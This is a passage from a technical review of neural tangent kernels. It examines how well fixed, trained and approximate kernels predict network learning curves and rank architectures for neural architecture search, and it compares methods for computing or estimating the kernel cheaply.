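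The network's measured error fell from 15.0 per cent with 500 images to 4.1 per cent with 64,000, an average exponent of about 0.27. The error fell somewhat more slowly than the exponent alone implies because the curve had begun to level off. On a second task, telling odd from even house numbers, the exponents were 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.19 for the initial kernel.

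*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) used the initial kernel of a residual network to predict how the linearised network's loss would fall with computation, on the task of telling living from non-living things in CIFAR-5m. The predicted power law closely matched the linearised network's actual loss. Its exponent was 0.05, which means that ten times the computation reduces the loss by only 11 per cent. Networks that were free to learn features did better than this law predicted. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) extends the theory to include feature learning, but on CIFAR-5m the networks eventually improved faster than even the extended theory predicted.

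### Which training choices matter

Vyas and colleagues repeated the dog-and-horse experiment with other widths and training settings. The infinite-width kernel's exponent was 0.213 in every comparison except the one without early stopping, where it was 0.219.

| | Network's exponent |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.307 |
| 16 channels | 0.276 |
| 1,024 channels | 0.279 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
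| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |
| All images in every step | 0.294 |
| No momentum | 0.310 |
| No early stopping, 512 channels | 0.292 |

The network kept its advantage under every change except the extreme cut in learning rate, which left it with a slightly lower exponent than the infinite-width kernel. Much of the advantage therefore seems to depend on taking steps of realistic size. This fits the theory, since *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists an infinitesimal learning rate among the conditions for equating a network with its kernel. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) also found, in the large empirical comparison *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, that high learning rates and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) break the correspondence.

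It is less clear whether the network's advantage would vanish completely with infinitesimal steps. Vyas and colleagues lowered the learning rate on a small synthetic task until the result stopped changing, and the network still beat both kernels. The same test was impractical on images, so they leave the question open.

The experiments on width are more troubling for anyone who wants to rank designs, because beyond a certain width the kernel improved while the network got worse. With 4,000 training images, the error of the initial kernel fell steadily towards that of the infinite-width kernel as the network grew wider. The network's error fell below that of the infinite-width kernel, then rose back towards it. The rise was clearer on the house numbers, where the researchers could test networks with up to 4,096 channels using 1,000 images.

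One possible fix is to approximate the network by a quadratic function of its weights instead of a linear one, which lets the kernel change but assumes that its rate of change stays fixed. Vyas and colleagues trained this quadratic model, and it did not reproduce the network's learning curve either.

### When theory expects the kernel to stay fixed

The proofs that a network behaves like its kernel require the network to be very wide. The review *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and the squared loss. If such a network is wide enough, then with high probability its test error stays within any chosen tolerance of its kernel's throughout training.

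Such results generally apply when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, whereas practical networks have far fewer units per layer than training images. The proof in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) also requires the width to grow as the sixth power of the depth, so doubling the depth multiplies the required width by 64. These conditions are sufficient, so a real network might still come close to its kernel at smaller widths.

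Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, worked out what happens when depth and width grow together. For fully connected ReLU networks, they derived how much a diagonal entry of the kernel, K(x, x), varies from one random initialisation to another. With the usual initialisation, the variation grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. If the input is as large as the hidden layers, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 15 per cent of the mean for ten layers of 1,000 units. It rises to 51 per cent for ten layers of 100 units and 171 per cent for fifty layers of 100 units. A score based on the size of the kernel would then depend heavily on the random draw for a deep, narrow network of this kind. (The formula does not cover the residual connections and batch normalisation that are common in search spaces.)

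They also calculated how much K(x, x) changes in the first step of training. If depth and width grow in proportion, the relative change tends to zero when the initial weights have low variance and to infinity when they have high variance. Hanin and Nica had earlier shown that at the usual initialisation, on the boundary between these two cases, the change grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. So among networks whose depth is comparable to their width, only those with low initial variance can keep a nearly constant kernel. But their condition number grows exponentially with depth, which makes them very hard to train. The initial kernel is therefore unlikely to describe a deep network that is easy to train.

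When Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks with 20 layers of 300 units on handwritten digits, the kernel changed noticeably even with low initial variance. Entries for pairs of digits in the same class grew relative to entries for pairs in different classes, most quickly early in training.

The choice of loss also matters, since classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss instead of squared loss. For two classes, the cross-entropy on one example is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the output in favour of the correct class. This never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing z. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001, for example, requires raising z from 4.6 to 9.2. The weights have to keep moving to produce these larger outputs, and they eventually leave the region where the linear approximation holds, however wide the network is.

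*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* proves that two changes to training keep a wide network close to its linearised version, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√width. The first penalises the distance of the weights from their starting values. The second is label smoothing, which replaces labels of 0 and 1 with probabilities in between. If the target is a 90 per cent probability for the correct class, the loss is lowest at an output of z = log 9, or about 2.2, and rises beyond it.

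In the paper's experiment, a four-layer network learned to tell odd from even digits. Its kernel diverged with ordinary labels. With label smoothing, the kernel settled, but well away from its starting point. With a small penalty tying the weights to their random starting values, the kernel stayed almost constant, even at a fairly low width. Label smoothing is common in practice, but few image classifiers use such a penalty.

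### Three tests of practical architectures

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested three other predictions that follow from a fixed kernel.

Natural gradient descent uses the curvature of the loss to take better steps. In theory it converges quickly if the kernel's smallest eigenvalue λ_min is positive and the matrix of the network's gradients changes by at most √λ_min/6 within a certain distance of the initial weights. One study moved the weights by that distance in random directions and measured the change in the gradients. Networks of moderate width met the eigenvalue condition, but no network tested met the gradient condition. A network with one hidden layer failed it even with ten million units and only 16 training points. A residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images missed it by many orders of magnitude, and using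 more images made the result worse.

Another test used bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and learns from the reward. The program has to balance choosing actions that look good against exploring those it knows little about, and kernel theory provides a formula for that balance. With realistic networks, the formula made the program explore almost all the time, and it did only marginally better than choosing at random. Making the network ten times as wide had no visible effect. Setting the balance to a well-chosen constant worked best.

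The last prediction is that wide networks forget less when they learn several tasks in turn, because their weights hardly move. This was true of a network with one hidden layer. Wide residual networks also forgot less if they trained only briefly on each task, but mainly because they had learned less. When they trained to high accuracy, greater width did not reduce forgetting, and the weights moved a long way at every width tested.

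None of these experiments compares the test error of a network with that of its kernel. The conditions for natural gradient descent are sufficient but not necessary, and training does not follow random directions. But the experiments show that widening common architectures within a practical range does not bring them close to the fixed-kernel regime.

### Kernels taken from trained networks

The after-kernel, taken from a network at the end of training, is a much better match. When Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n images and then ran regression with its after-kernel on the same images, the test error was close to the network's at every dataset size. The result was similar when they ran the regression on n new images, so the after-kernel also works with images the network was not trained on.

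Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, found the same for a network that predicts the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting, using only the proportions of its chemical elements. They analysed 16,414 compounds from SuperCon, a database of superconducting materials. The table gives the prediction errors in kelvin.

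| | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 | 7.20 |
| Regression with the after-kernel | 2.24 | 7.61 |
| Regression with the initial kernel | 21.7 | 31.9 |

The after-kernel's mean error is only 6 per cent higher than the network's. Training also changed which materials the kernel treats as similar. For example, the after-kernel places CeCoIn₅ near YbRh₂Si₂, although they share no elements. Both are metals in which electrons behave as if they were unusually heavy, a fact that was not in the training data.

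The initial kernel's mean error of 21.7 K is suspiciously high. Kaplan and colleagues list an average transition temperature of 17.5 K, so predicting zero for every compound would give a mean error of only about 17.5 K. Kernel ridge regression with a very large ridge also predicts close to zero, so a better choice of ridge should have reduced the error to about that level or lower. The tenfold gap between the kernels therefore probably overstates how much training improved the kernel, though there is no reason to doubt that it did improve.

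The architecture of most networks also gives reason to expect after-kernels to do well. The last layer is usually linear, so the after-kernel's gradients include the features in the trained network's last hidden layer, and a weighted sum of those features can reproduce the network's output exactly. Regression still has to find good weights from the labels, but it starts with features the network has already learned.

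After-kernels are useful for studying what a network has learned, but not for choosing a network before training it, because they are computed from the trained network. By that point, one can measure the network's accuracy directly.

The after-kernel keeps improving as the network trains, so taking it from a smaller or shorter run would save computation but give a worse kernel. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on up to 1,024,000 images, extracted each after-kernel and fitted it to 500 images. The test error fell as the network's training set grew, right up to the largest size. They also extracted kernels after training on 16,000 and 64,000 images and measured their learning curves. The kernel from 64,000 images had lower errors, but the exponents were only 0.103 and 0.097 respectively, so the error of both kernels fell more slowly than that of a network that goes on adapting its features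 as the data grow. Both kernels already contain what the network learned from its training set, so further images add less, and the low exponents don't mean that these kernels are worse than the initial one.

The kernel also improves through most of a training run. Earlier studies, including one by Fort and colleagues, had reported that the kernel changes rapidly in the first few epochs and much more slowly afterwards. Vyas and colleagues extracted kernels at many points while training on 64,000 images and found that the kernel's error stayed almost constant for about half an epoch. The error then fell in a straight line on a log-log plot against training time, until the network had nearly fitted its training set at around 32 epochs.

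The two descriptions are compatible. If the kernel's error falls by a tenth whenever the training time doubles, it falls by a tenth between epochs 1 and 2 and by another tenth between epochs 16 and 32. On a linear time axis this looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one, but much of the total improvement comes late. A kernel measured after three or five epochs, as in label-gradient alignment, therefore reflects only part of what the network learns by the end of training.

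### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

Fine-tuning is a more promising case for a fixed kernel, because the network starts with useful features. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) explain in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* that training raises the kernel's alignment with the task, and that the weights generally have to move less to fit a well-aligned target. The linear approximation should therefore be more accurate when the new task resembles the old one.

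The original proofs rely on random initial weights, so they do not cover fine-tuning. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) builds on a result by Sun and Raskutti, who extended the fixed-kernel limit to fully connected networks that start from trained weights. Like the original, their result applies to very wide networks, and it doesn't establish how close an actual language model is to the limit.

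In experiments, whether a language model stays near its kernel depends on the task and the fine-tuning method. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), which builds a fine-tuning method on the linear approximation, cites earlier empirical support for that approximation in pretrained models. But Malladi and colleagues found that a fixed kernel does not describe every task. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues added the kind of penalty that in theory keeps the kernel constant under the cross-entropy loss, and it closed only part of the gap between a model and its linearised version.

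### Does the kernel order tasks correctly?

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give the best evidence that a kernel can correctly rank tasks by difficulty even when it mispredicts a network's errors on them. They created new tasks from the CIFAR-10 images by choosing one eigenvector of the initial kernel per task and labelling each image by the sign of its entry. Kernel theory predicts that tasks from eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues are harder to learn. The team then trained several networks, from small to large, and their linearised versions on each task.

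Both the networks and their linearised versions were less accurate on tasks with smaller eigenvalues. The networks also took longer to fit these harder tasks, and their weights moved further. But the linearised versions were much more accurate than the networks, which is the opposite of the usual result in image recognition.

In a second set of tasks, a flat boundary separated the two classes, and only its direction varied. The researchers used the initial kernel to predict which directions a convolutional network would find easiest. The predicted order was again broadly correct, but the accuracy gap was reversed, with the networks far more accurate than their linearised versions. The kernel thus ranked the tasks well whether it did better or worse than the network.

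Some of the networks beat their linearised versions by a wide margin on real labels (five CIFAR-10 classes against the other five), but mostly when trained on more data. This fits the steeper learning curves that Vyas and colleagues found a year later.

These experiments also show that greater alignment after training does not always mean better generalisation. Training a network on one eigenvector's labels raised the kernel's alignment with that target far more than with any other. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a residual network on the labels from the 400th eigenvector, the after-kernel fitted the training set much faster than the initial kernel but had much lower test accuracy. This loss of accuracy appeared within a few epochs. The labels were artificial, and on real labels the same process improved accuracy for some networks. Still, a score based on alignment with the training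 labels can't distinguish useful adaptation from overfitting.

### Does the kernel order designs correctly?

Ordering tasks means changing the labels while keeping the network fixed, whereas architecture search means changing the network while keeping the labels fixed. Success at one does not imply success at the other.

Suppose feature learning multiplies each design's kernel error by some factor. If two designs have kernel errors of 20 and 25 per cent and the factor is 0.5 for both, the networks' errors are 10 and 12.5 per cent. The kernel ranks the designs correctly, although it predicts twice the actual error for each. If the second design's factor is 0.38 instead, its error is 9.5 per cent and the ranking is wrong. The ranking is correct as long as the first design's factor is less than 1.25 times the second's, where 1.25 is the ratio of their kernel errors. This includes every case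 in which feature learning reduces the first design's error by a larger proportion.

For good designs, this tolerance is small. The best design in NAS-Bench-201 has an error of 5.63 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the plain ResNet's error is 7 per cent higher, at 6.03. A kernel whose errors differed in the same proportion would rank the two designs correctly only if their factors agreed to within about 7 per cent. The learning curves suggest that this is hard to achieve. In Vyas and colleagues' experiments, changing the width from 64 channels to 16 lowered the exponent from 0.307 to 0.276. That difference is enough to change the ratio of two errors by 13 per cent as the training set grows from 1,000 to 50,000 images.

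Some evidence suggests that networks' advantage over their kernels is similar across designs. Arora and colleagues compared convolutional networks with their infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10 and found that global average pooling, which averages the features over all positions in the image, added 8 to 10 percentage points to the accuracy of both. The networks remained 5 to 6 points more accurate than the kernels. Comparing the kernels alone would have correctly favoured the designs with pooling, and Arora and colleagues propose using a kernel's validation accuracy to select architectures. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) found that the kernels of more complex architectures also have larger exponents on CIFAR-5m, so kernels capture some of the advantages of better designs.

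Across families of designs, though, trained networks can do better or worse than their kernels. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that kernels outperform fully connected networks of finite width but do worse than convolutional ones. Results also vary within the convolutional family. In *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021), the kernel of a two-layer design reached 87.9 per cent accuracy, while a finite network of the same design reached about 83 per cent at best. In an earlier study by Shankar and colleagues, networks with many more layers beat their kernels. Ranking designs by their kernels would therefore tend to underrate deeper designs relative to shallow ones.

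The initial kernel can also be a poor guide to width. In the experiments with 4,000 images and with house numbers, choosing by the initial kernel would have meant picking the widest network, although an intermediate width gave the lowest error. The initial kernel's similarity to the infinite-width kernel may be a better guide. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) keeps the number of connections fixed, so networks become sparser as they grow wider. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate width, close to the width at which the two kernels were most similar. But that rule can't be general, because without this constraint the kernels of ordinary networks keep getting closer to the infinite-width kernel as width increases, even at widths where accuracy falls.

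Wei and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks and found that these also differ in how much they gain over their kernels. Mok and colleagues saw alignment rise sharply in good designs and stay flat in bad ones, which suggests that good designs gain more from feature learning. This would help preserve a kernel's ranking if the good designs also had better initial kernels. However, initial-kernel scores show only weak correlations outside NAS-Bench-201, so there is little reason to think they do.

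In the most direct test so far, Park and colleagues used regression with the empirical NTK to rank designs from NAS-Bench-101, and ordered about two thirds of the pairs correctly. The ranking is therefore informative even though some designs gain more from feature learning than others, but these differences may well account for many of the errors. Some errors probably also come from the small sample, since the regression used only 100 training images. Repeating the test with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and all ten outputs would require a kernel matrix with 250 billion entries for every design.

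## Computing the whole kernel at lower cost

The full kernel of one network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 1 terabyte. With N inputs and k outputs, the matrix has (Nk)² entries, or 250 billion four-byte numbers in this case. A matrix with one entry per pair of images, as for a network with a single output, takes 10 gigabytes.

| | Full kernel | One entry per pair of images |
|---|---|---|
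| 32 images, 10 classes | 0.4 MB | 4 KB |
| 1,000 images, 10 classes | 400 MB | 4 MB |
| 50,000 images, 10 classes | 1 TB | 10 GB |
| 1.3 million images, 1,000 classes | 6.8 million TB | 6.8 TB |

Computing time grows even faster than storage. Kernel regression solves a system of equations, and the time this takes can grow with the cube of the number of rows in the matrix, so going from one output to ten can multiply the time by 1,000. Filling in the matrix is also slow. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, estimate that this would take at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations for a ResNet-50 on 1.3 million ImageNet images, even with one entry per pair of images.

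Search methods avoid most of this by using very few images. TE-NAS uses 32, so even the full matrix is tiny, and the gradients take up more memory than the matrix. For a network with a million parameters and ten outputs, the 320 gradients on that batch take up 1.3 gigabytes.

One can compute the exact kernel matrix with less work, or approximate it by using fewer outputs, parameters or inputs. An inaccurate approximation can still be useful for ranking designs, provided its errors are similar enough across designs to preserve their order.

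### Three ways to compute the exact kernel

Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, analysed the standard method and proposed two faster ones. Below, P is the number of parameters and F is the time for one forward pass, which computes the network's outputs for one input.

The standard method, Jacobian contraction, follows the definition of the kernel. The program runs a backward pass for each output on each input, which gives Nk gradients, and then takes the inner product of every pair. The total time is proportional to

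NkF + N²k²P

The program can add up the kernel layer by layer, so it only needs to hold one layer's gradients in memory at a time. The gradients for a wide layer can still fill the memory.

NTK-vector products avoid the inner products. Let J(x) be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the k outputs on x. The kernel's k-by-k block for two inputs is J(x) J(x′)ᵀ, so its product with a vector v is

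K(x, x′) v = J(x) [ J(x′)ᵀ v ]

A backward pass on x′ computes the bracket, which is a direction in parameter space. A forward pass on x that also tracks derivatives then gives how fast the outputs on x change along that direction. If v selects a single output, the result is one column of the block, so k repetitions give the whole block. In effect, the program takes an infinitesimal training step on x′ and measures the response on x. This method takes time proportional to N²kF and about as much memory as contraction.

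Whether this is faster depends mainly on how F compares with kP. A fully connected network uses each weight once per forward pass, so F is about P and the method saves a factor of up to k. A convolution reuses each weight at every position in the image, so F can be a thousand times P. For 32 images of 32 by 32 pixels, ten classes and a convolutional network that keeps the full resolution throughout, NTK-vector products would need about 24 times as many operations as contraction by these formulas.

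The third method, structured derivatives, makes use of the repetitive form of the gradients. Each weight's gradient is a feature times a backward signal, so a fully connected layer contributes a product of two short inner products:

(features of x · features of x′) × (signals of x · signals of x′)

Suppose the features are (1, 2) and (3, 1) and the signals are (1, 1) and (2, 0). The two inner products are 5 and 2, so the contribution is 10. The full weight gradients are (1, 2, 1, 2) and (6, 2, 0, 0), and their inner product is also 10. For a layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs, the inner product of the gradients takes a million multiplications, while the method using features and signals takes about 2,000 and doesn't require forming the gradients.

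Other kinds of layer have their own structure, but writing a separate rule for every pair of operations in JAX, the software library that Novak and colleagues used, would take more than 10,000 rules. They first linearise the network, which leaves its kernel unchanged and reduces the operations to 56 linear ones. They then write rules that describe the structure of individual operations, and a general routine combines these rules. Rules for 21 of the 56 operations were enough for their experiments.

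The table compares the methods for a fully connected network with L layers of width W. The example has ten layers of 1,000 units, ten outputs and 32 inputs. The formulas show only the leading terms, and all three methods must also store the kernel, the weights and the activations.

| | Time | Example (operations) | Extra memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian contraction | N²k²LW² | 1 trillion | NkW² | 1.3 GB |
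| NTK-vector products | N²kLW² | 100 billion | NkW² | 1.3 GB |
| Structured derivatives | NkLW² + N²k²LW | 4 billion | NkW | 1.3 MB |

For fully connected networks, contraction is never the best choice. Structured derivatives are best when there are fewer outputs than units per layer, and NTK-vector products are best when there are more outputs than units per layer or only one pair of inputs.

For convolutional networks, structured derivatives generally still reduce computation time, but they save memory only if the number of positions in the image is smaller than k times the number of channels. This is usually true with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But a 16-channel layer on a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, while k times the number of channels is only 160. The small networks in search benchmarks may therefore benefit less than the large ones that motivated the method.

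### Measured speed

On a ten-layer fully connected network, structured derivatives were consistently the fastest method. They could handle layers up to eight times as wide as the other methods could, and so up to 64 times as many parameters. They were faster than computing the gradients alone, because they don't form the gradients. NTK-vector products were less reliably fast, and on graphics cards they took about as long as contraction or longer when the network had 16 outputs.

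Novak and colleagues also computed the full 1,000-by-1,000 block for pairs of ImageNet images, using residual networks, vision transformers and other large models. Structured derivatives was often the only method that fitted in memory. Arora and colleagues had earlier computed kernels for a 20-layer convolutional network with 128 channels. On the same type of graphics card, the new method could handle 2,048 channels, which means at least 256 times as many parameters.

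The empirical kernel can also take less time to compute than the infinite-width one. For a 20-layer convolutional network with pooling, earlier programs took 2 to 3 milliseconds per entry to compute the infinite-width kernel on CIFAR-10. Structured derivatives took at most 0.014 milliseconds per entry to compute the empirical kernel of the 128-channel version. At those rates, computing the kernel for all distinct pairs among 50,000 images would take about five hours instead of 29 to 43 days.

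The infinite-width kernel also has no exact formula for many common components, including max-pooling, standard attention and various kinds of normalisation. NAS-Bench-201 designs use batch normalisation, so the empirical kernel is the practical choice for them.

### Would the full kernel rank designs better?

An exact method gives the same matrix apart from rounding, so any score computed from it ranks the designs the same way. It is less clear whether the full matrix would rank them better than the reduced matrices researchers have used.

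According to Novak and colleagues, TE-NAS and Park and colleagues both avoided the computation the full kernel requires by using the gradient of a single number, such as one output or the sum of all outputs. If so, the published correlations of −0.42 for the condition number on NAS-Bench-201 and 0.315 for NTK regression on NAS-Bench-101 are for reduced kernels. Novak and colleagues expect the full kernel to be a better proxy, but they report no test of how well it ranks architectures.

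Such a test should be practical. Lee and Ham found that computing the two TE-NAS scores took 1.3 seconds per design. If the full kernel took ten times as long, scoring the 6,466 structurally distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201 would take about a day on one graphics card.

### Replacing the outputs with their sum

Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied one such reduction, which they call the sum of logits (a logit is a classifier's raw output for one class). They replace the k outputs with a single number,

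g(x) = (1/√k) Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

and compute an ordinary N-by-N kernel from its gradients. They then use this kernel for every class and set the entries that link different classes to zero. This divides the storage by k² and the time for regression by up to k³.

The approximation works in a wide, untrained network because each class has its own random weights in the last layer. The gradients of two different outputs are therefore nearly orthogonal, so the entries between classes are small. The entries within a class are nearly the same for every class because the weights all come from the same distribution.

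Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, for one pair of inputs, the relative error of the approximate block in Frobenius norm is of order 1/√n with high probability, where n is the width. The theorem covers fully connected networks with ReLU-type units at initialisation. The initial weights must be independent, with variance equal to one over the previous layer's width, and the hidden layers must grow in proportion. The same rate holds for the block's largest eigenvalue and for kernel regression predictions. The researchers say that known techniques would extend the results to other architectures.

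They have no such proof for the smallest eigenvalue, which the condition number depends on. An error that is small compared with the whole matrix can still be far larger than the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. For example, if the eigenvalues range from 0.01 to 100, an error of 1 per cent of the largest is 100 times the smallest.

The approximate kernel's condition number can be too low but never too high. The approximate kernel is the full kernel restricted to changes that move all the outputs for an image by the same amount, so its eigenvalues lie between the full kernel's smallest and largest. The error has the same direction when one output is used instead of the sum.

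In experiments with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the approximation at initialisation generally improved with width for all four architectures. The exception was the condition number of an eight-layer convolutional network. The true smallest eigenvalue of its kernel was close to zero, while the approximate one stayed above 0.001, so the approximation made a very badly conditioned kernel look much better conditioned.

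An error like this can reverse a ranking. Suppose two designs both have a largest eigenvalue of 10. The first has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.000001, which the approximation raises to 0.001, so its condition number falls from 10 million to 10,000. The second has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.0005 in both kernels, so its condition number stays at 20,000. The second design ranks far ahead of the first under the full kernel but behind it under the approximate one.

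### What happens to the approximation after training

The theorems no longer apply once training changes the weights. Mohamadi and colleagues trained their networks for 200 epochs and found that the approximate kernel moved away from the full one in Frobenius norm, largest eigenvalue and condition number, though not steadily.

The sum of the outputs is a questionable choice for classifiers in particular, because adding the same amount to every output changes the sum but not the predicted probabilities. Suppose training makes the gradients of two outputs oppose each other, so that the kernel block for an image has rows (4, −3) and (−3, 4). The sum-of-logits value is (4 − 3 − 3 + 4)/2 = 1. The corresponding value for the difference between the outputs, which decides the class, is (4 + 3 + 3 + 4)/2 = 7.

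However, the difference between the two kernels' regression predictions almost vanished within 50 epochs, even as the kernels themselves grew further apart. The approximate kernel also nearly always gave higher test accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues can't fully explain either result, but they suggest that ignoring the interactions between classes may act as a form of regularisation. On this evidence, the approximation is safer for scores based on regression accuracy than for those based on the condition number.

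With the smaller matrix, Mohamadi and colleagues could run regression on the whole of CIFAR-10. They put its storage at 18 gigabytes in eight-byte numbers, compared with 1.8 terabytes for the full matrix. On a handwritten-digit task in which a program chooses which images to have labelled next, the approximation worked as well as the full kernel and took about 15 per cent of the time. But they acknowledge that even their kernel takes more computation than training the network, so using it on the full dataset can't serve as a shortcut in architecture search.

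They report no rank correlation across designs, and their closest result is a comparison of networks of different widths. Regression with the approximate kernel became more accurate as width increased and then levelled off, but the trained networks' accuracy did not improve much. Ranking these networks by the kernel's accuracy would therefore favour wider ones for little gain in trained accuracy, as would ranking by the initial kernels in Vyas and colleagues' experiments. This is a weakness of the kernel itself and not necessarily of the approximation.

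### Shortening the gradients by random projection

A gradient has one entry per parameter, but the kernel depends only on inner products between gradients. A random projection multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, giving much shorter vectors with nearly the same inner products. Mahowald and colleagues use random projection as one step of their method, as Deshpande and colleagues did in theirs.

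The guarantee comes from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For n vectors and a chosen error ε, some linear map to d dimensions preserves all the squared distances between them to within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that

d > 8 ln(n) / ε²

A suitably scaled random projection achieves this with high probability. For an error of 10 per cent, d has to be about 5,500 for 1,000 gradients and about 8,700 for 50,000, whatever the number of parameters. With 11 million parameters, 1,000 gradients take up 44 gigabytes before the projection and 22 megabytes after it.

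Inner products follow from distances, because

u · v = ½ ( ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖u − v‖² )

if the projection preserves the lengths of the vectors as well. The resulting error is proportional to the squared lengths of the gradients, not to the kernel entry itself. For two perpendicular gradients of length 1, the true entry is 0, and with ε = 0.1 the formula allows an error of up to 0.2. The appendix to the 2026 paper assumes that the relative error of every entry and every eigenvalue is small, which is more than the lemma guarantees.

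Projection again distorts the small eigenvalues. A kernel computed from vectors of length d has at most d eigenvalues above zero, so projecting 50,000 gradients to 8,700 dimensions makes at least 41,300 eigenvalues exactly zero. The condition number is then infinite for every design. The large eigenvalues can still be accurate.

If d is much larger than the number of gradients, the projection approximately preserves all the eigenvalues. Standard results for random matrices imply that projecting 32 gradients to 5,000 dimensions typically changes each eigenvalue by less than about 17 per cent, and therefore the condition number by a factor of at most about 1.4. This should preserve the order of designs whose condition numbers differ widely, but not the order of designs whose condition numbers are similar.

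Projection still requires computing each gradient first. With an ordinary dense random matrix, projecting N gradients takes about NPd multiplications, while computing their kernel directly takes N²P. Projection therefore saves arithmetic only if d is smaller than N, but the projected kernel then loses the smallest eigenvalues. For a small batch, projection mainly saves memory.

### Using fewer inputs

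Any score from a small batch already reduces the data, and the rank correlations for TE-NAS include whatever error that causes. A more careful approach is to choose a few inputs whose gradients represent the rest. If Z is the small set and X the full one, the approximate kernel on X is

K(X, Z) K(Z, Z)⁻¹ K(Z, X)

The toy model's kernel has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with eigenvalues 3 and 1. If we keep only the first input, the approximation has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0.5), with eigenvalues 2.5 and 0. It keeps most of the larger eigenvalue and loses the smaller one.

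Mahowald and colleagues create new images instead of selecting real ones. Their distilled NTK has three steps, which they tested mainly with a trained ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes:

1. They generate a small set of artificial images whose features inside the trained network match averages of the real images' features. This reduces the number of gradients to compute by a factor of 20 to 100.
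2. They shorten each gradient by random projection.
3. They combine the remaining gradients into a few synthetic ones, using the leading eigenvectors of the kernel.

The last step is possible because the kernels are highly repetitive. For 500 artificial images, between 31 and 41 eigenvectors accounted for 95 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues, depending on the class. The images fall into clusters, and most synthetic gradients represent variation within one cluster. These gradients miss roughly 14 per cent of the overall variation, so the program adds others that combine gradients from different clusters.

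With five synthetic gradients, kernel regression classified 76 per cent of the test images correctly and matched the trained network's predictions on 78 per cent. Methods that selected five existing gradients, at random or by clustering, did much worse. The three steps together reduced computation and storage by a factor of up to about 100,000.

These results are about reproducing the predictions of one trained network. Mahowald and colleagues report no comparison of architectures, so they do not show whether distillation preserves the order of designs. Distillation would also be awkward to use in a search, because its first step needs a trained network and the search is meant to avoid training every candidate. One set of artificial images could serve all the candidates, but it might represent the kernels of some designs better than others, depending on how closely they resemble the network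 that produced it.

### Estimating the matrix from random steps

Hirsch and Pichi (2025), in *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights*, needed a kernel they could update throughout training. Their networks learn to solve differential equations, and the loss has separate terms for the equation and the boundary conditions. A common method uses the kernel to weight these terms so that the errors shrink at similar rates.

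Their program draws a random vector g with one entry per training point, moves the parameters a small distance along the sum of the points' gradients weighted by g, and measures how the errors change. Dividing this change by the step size gives approximately Kg. Multiplying the result by gᵀ gives a matrix whose average over many draws is K, apart from a small error due to the finite step.

The toy model, with random signs as the entries of g, shows why. For g = (1, 1), Kg is (3, 3), and the product has rows (3, 3) and (3, 3). For g = (1, −1), Kg is (1, −1), and the product has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Neither product is close to K, but their average has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is K.

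The average converges slowly for larger matrices. In a test with 50 data points, Hirsch and Pichi needed about 20,000 random draws to match the true 50-by-50 kernel well. Vectors that each pick out a single column would have needed only 50 steps. The random method makes sense in their setting because they take one draw per training step and keep a running average. This makes training take about 2.5 times as long. They also need only the traces of parts of the kernel, which random draws estimate much more accurately than the full matrix.

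When an architecture search evaluates an untrained candidate, there are no training steps over which to spread the draws. Hirsch and Pichi use the estimates only to weight loss terms and report no ranking of architectures. For a small batch, computing exact columns would rank candidates more reliably with less computation.

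## Estimating single properties of the kernel without building it

Most of the predictors reduce the kernel to one or two numbers, such as its trace or condition number. A program can often estimate such a number from a few passes through the network without storing the matrix. These estimates are good for quantities that depend mainly on the large eigenvalues but poor for those that depend on the smallest.

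### The trace from random signs

Hutchinson's estimator, which dates from 1989, probes the kernel with random vectors. Let v be a list with one entry per row of K, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Then

vᵀKv = Σᵢ vᵢ² Kᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ vᵢ vⱼ Kᵢⱼ

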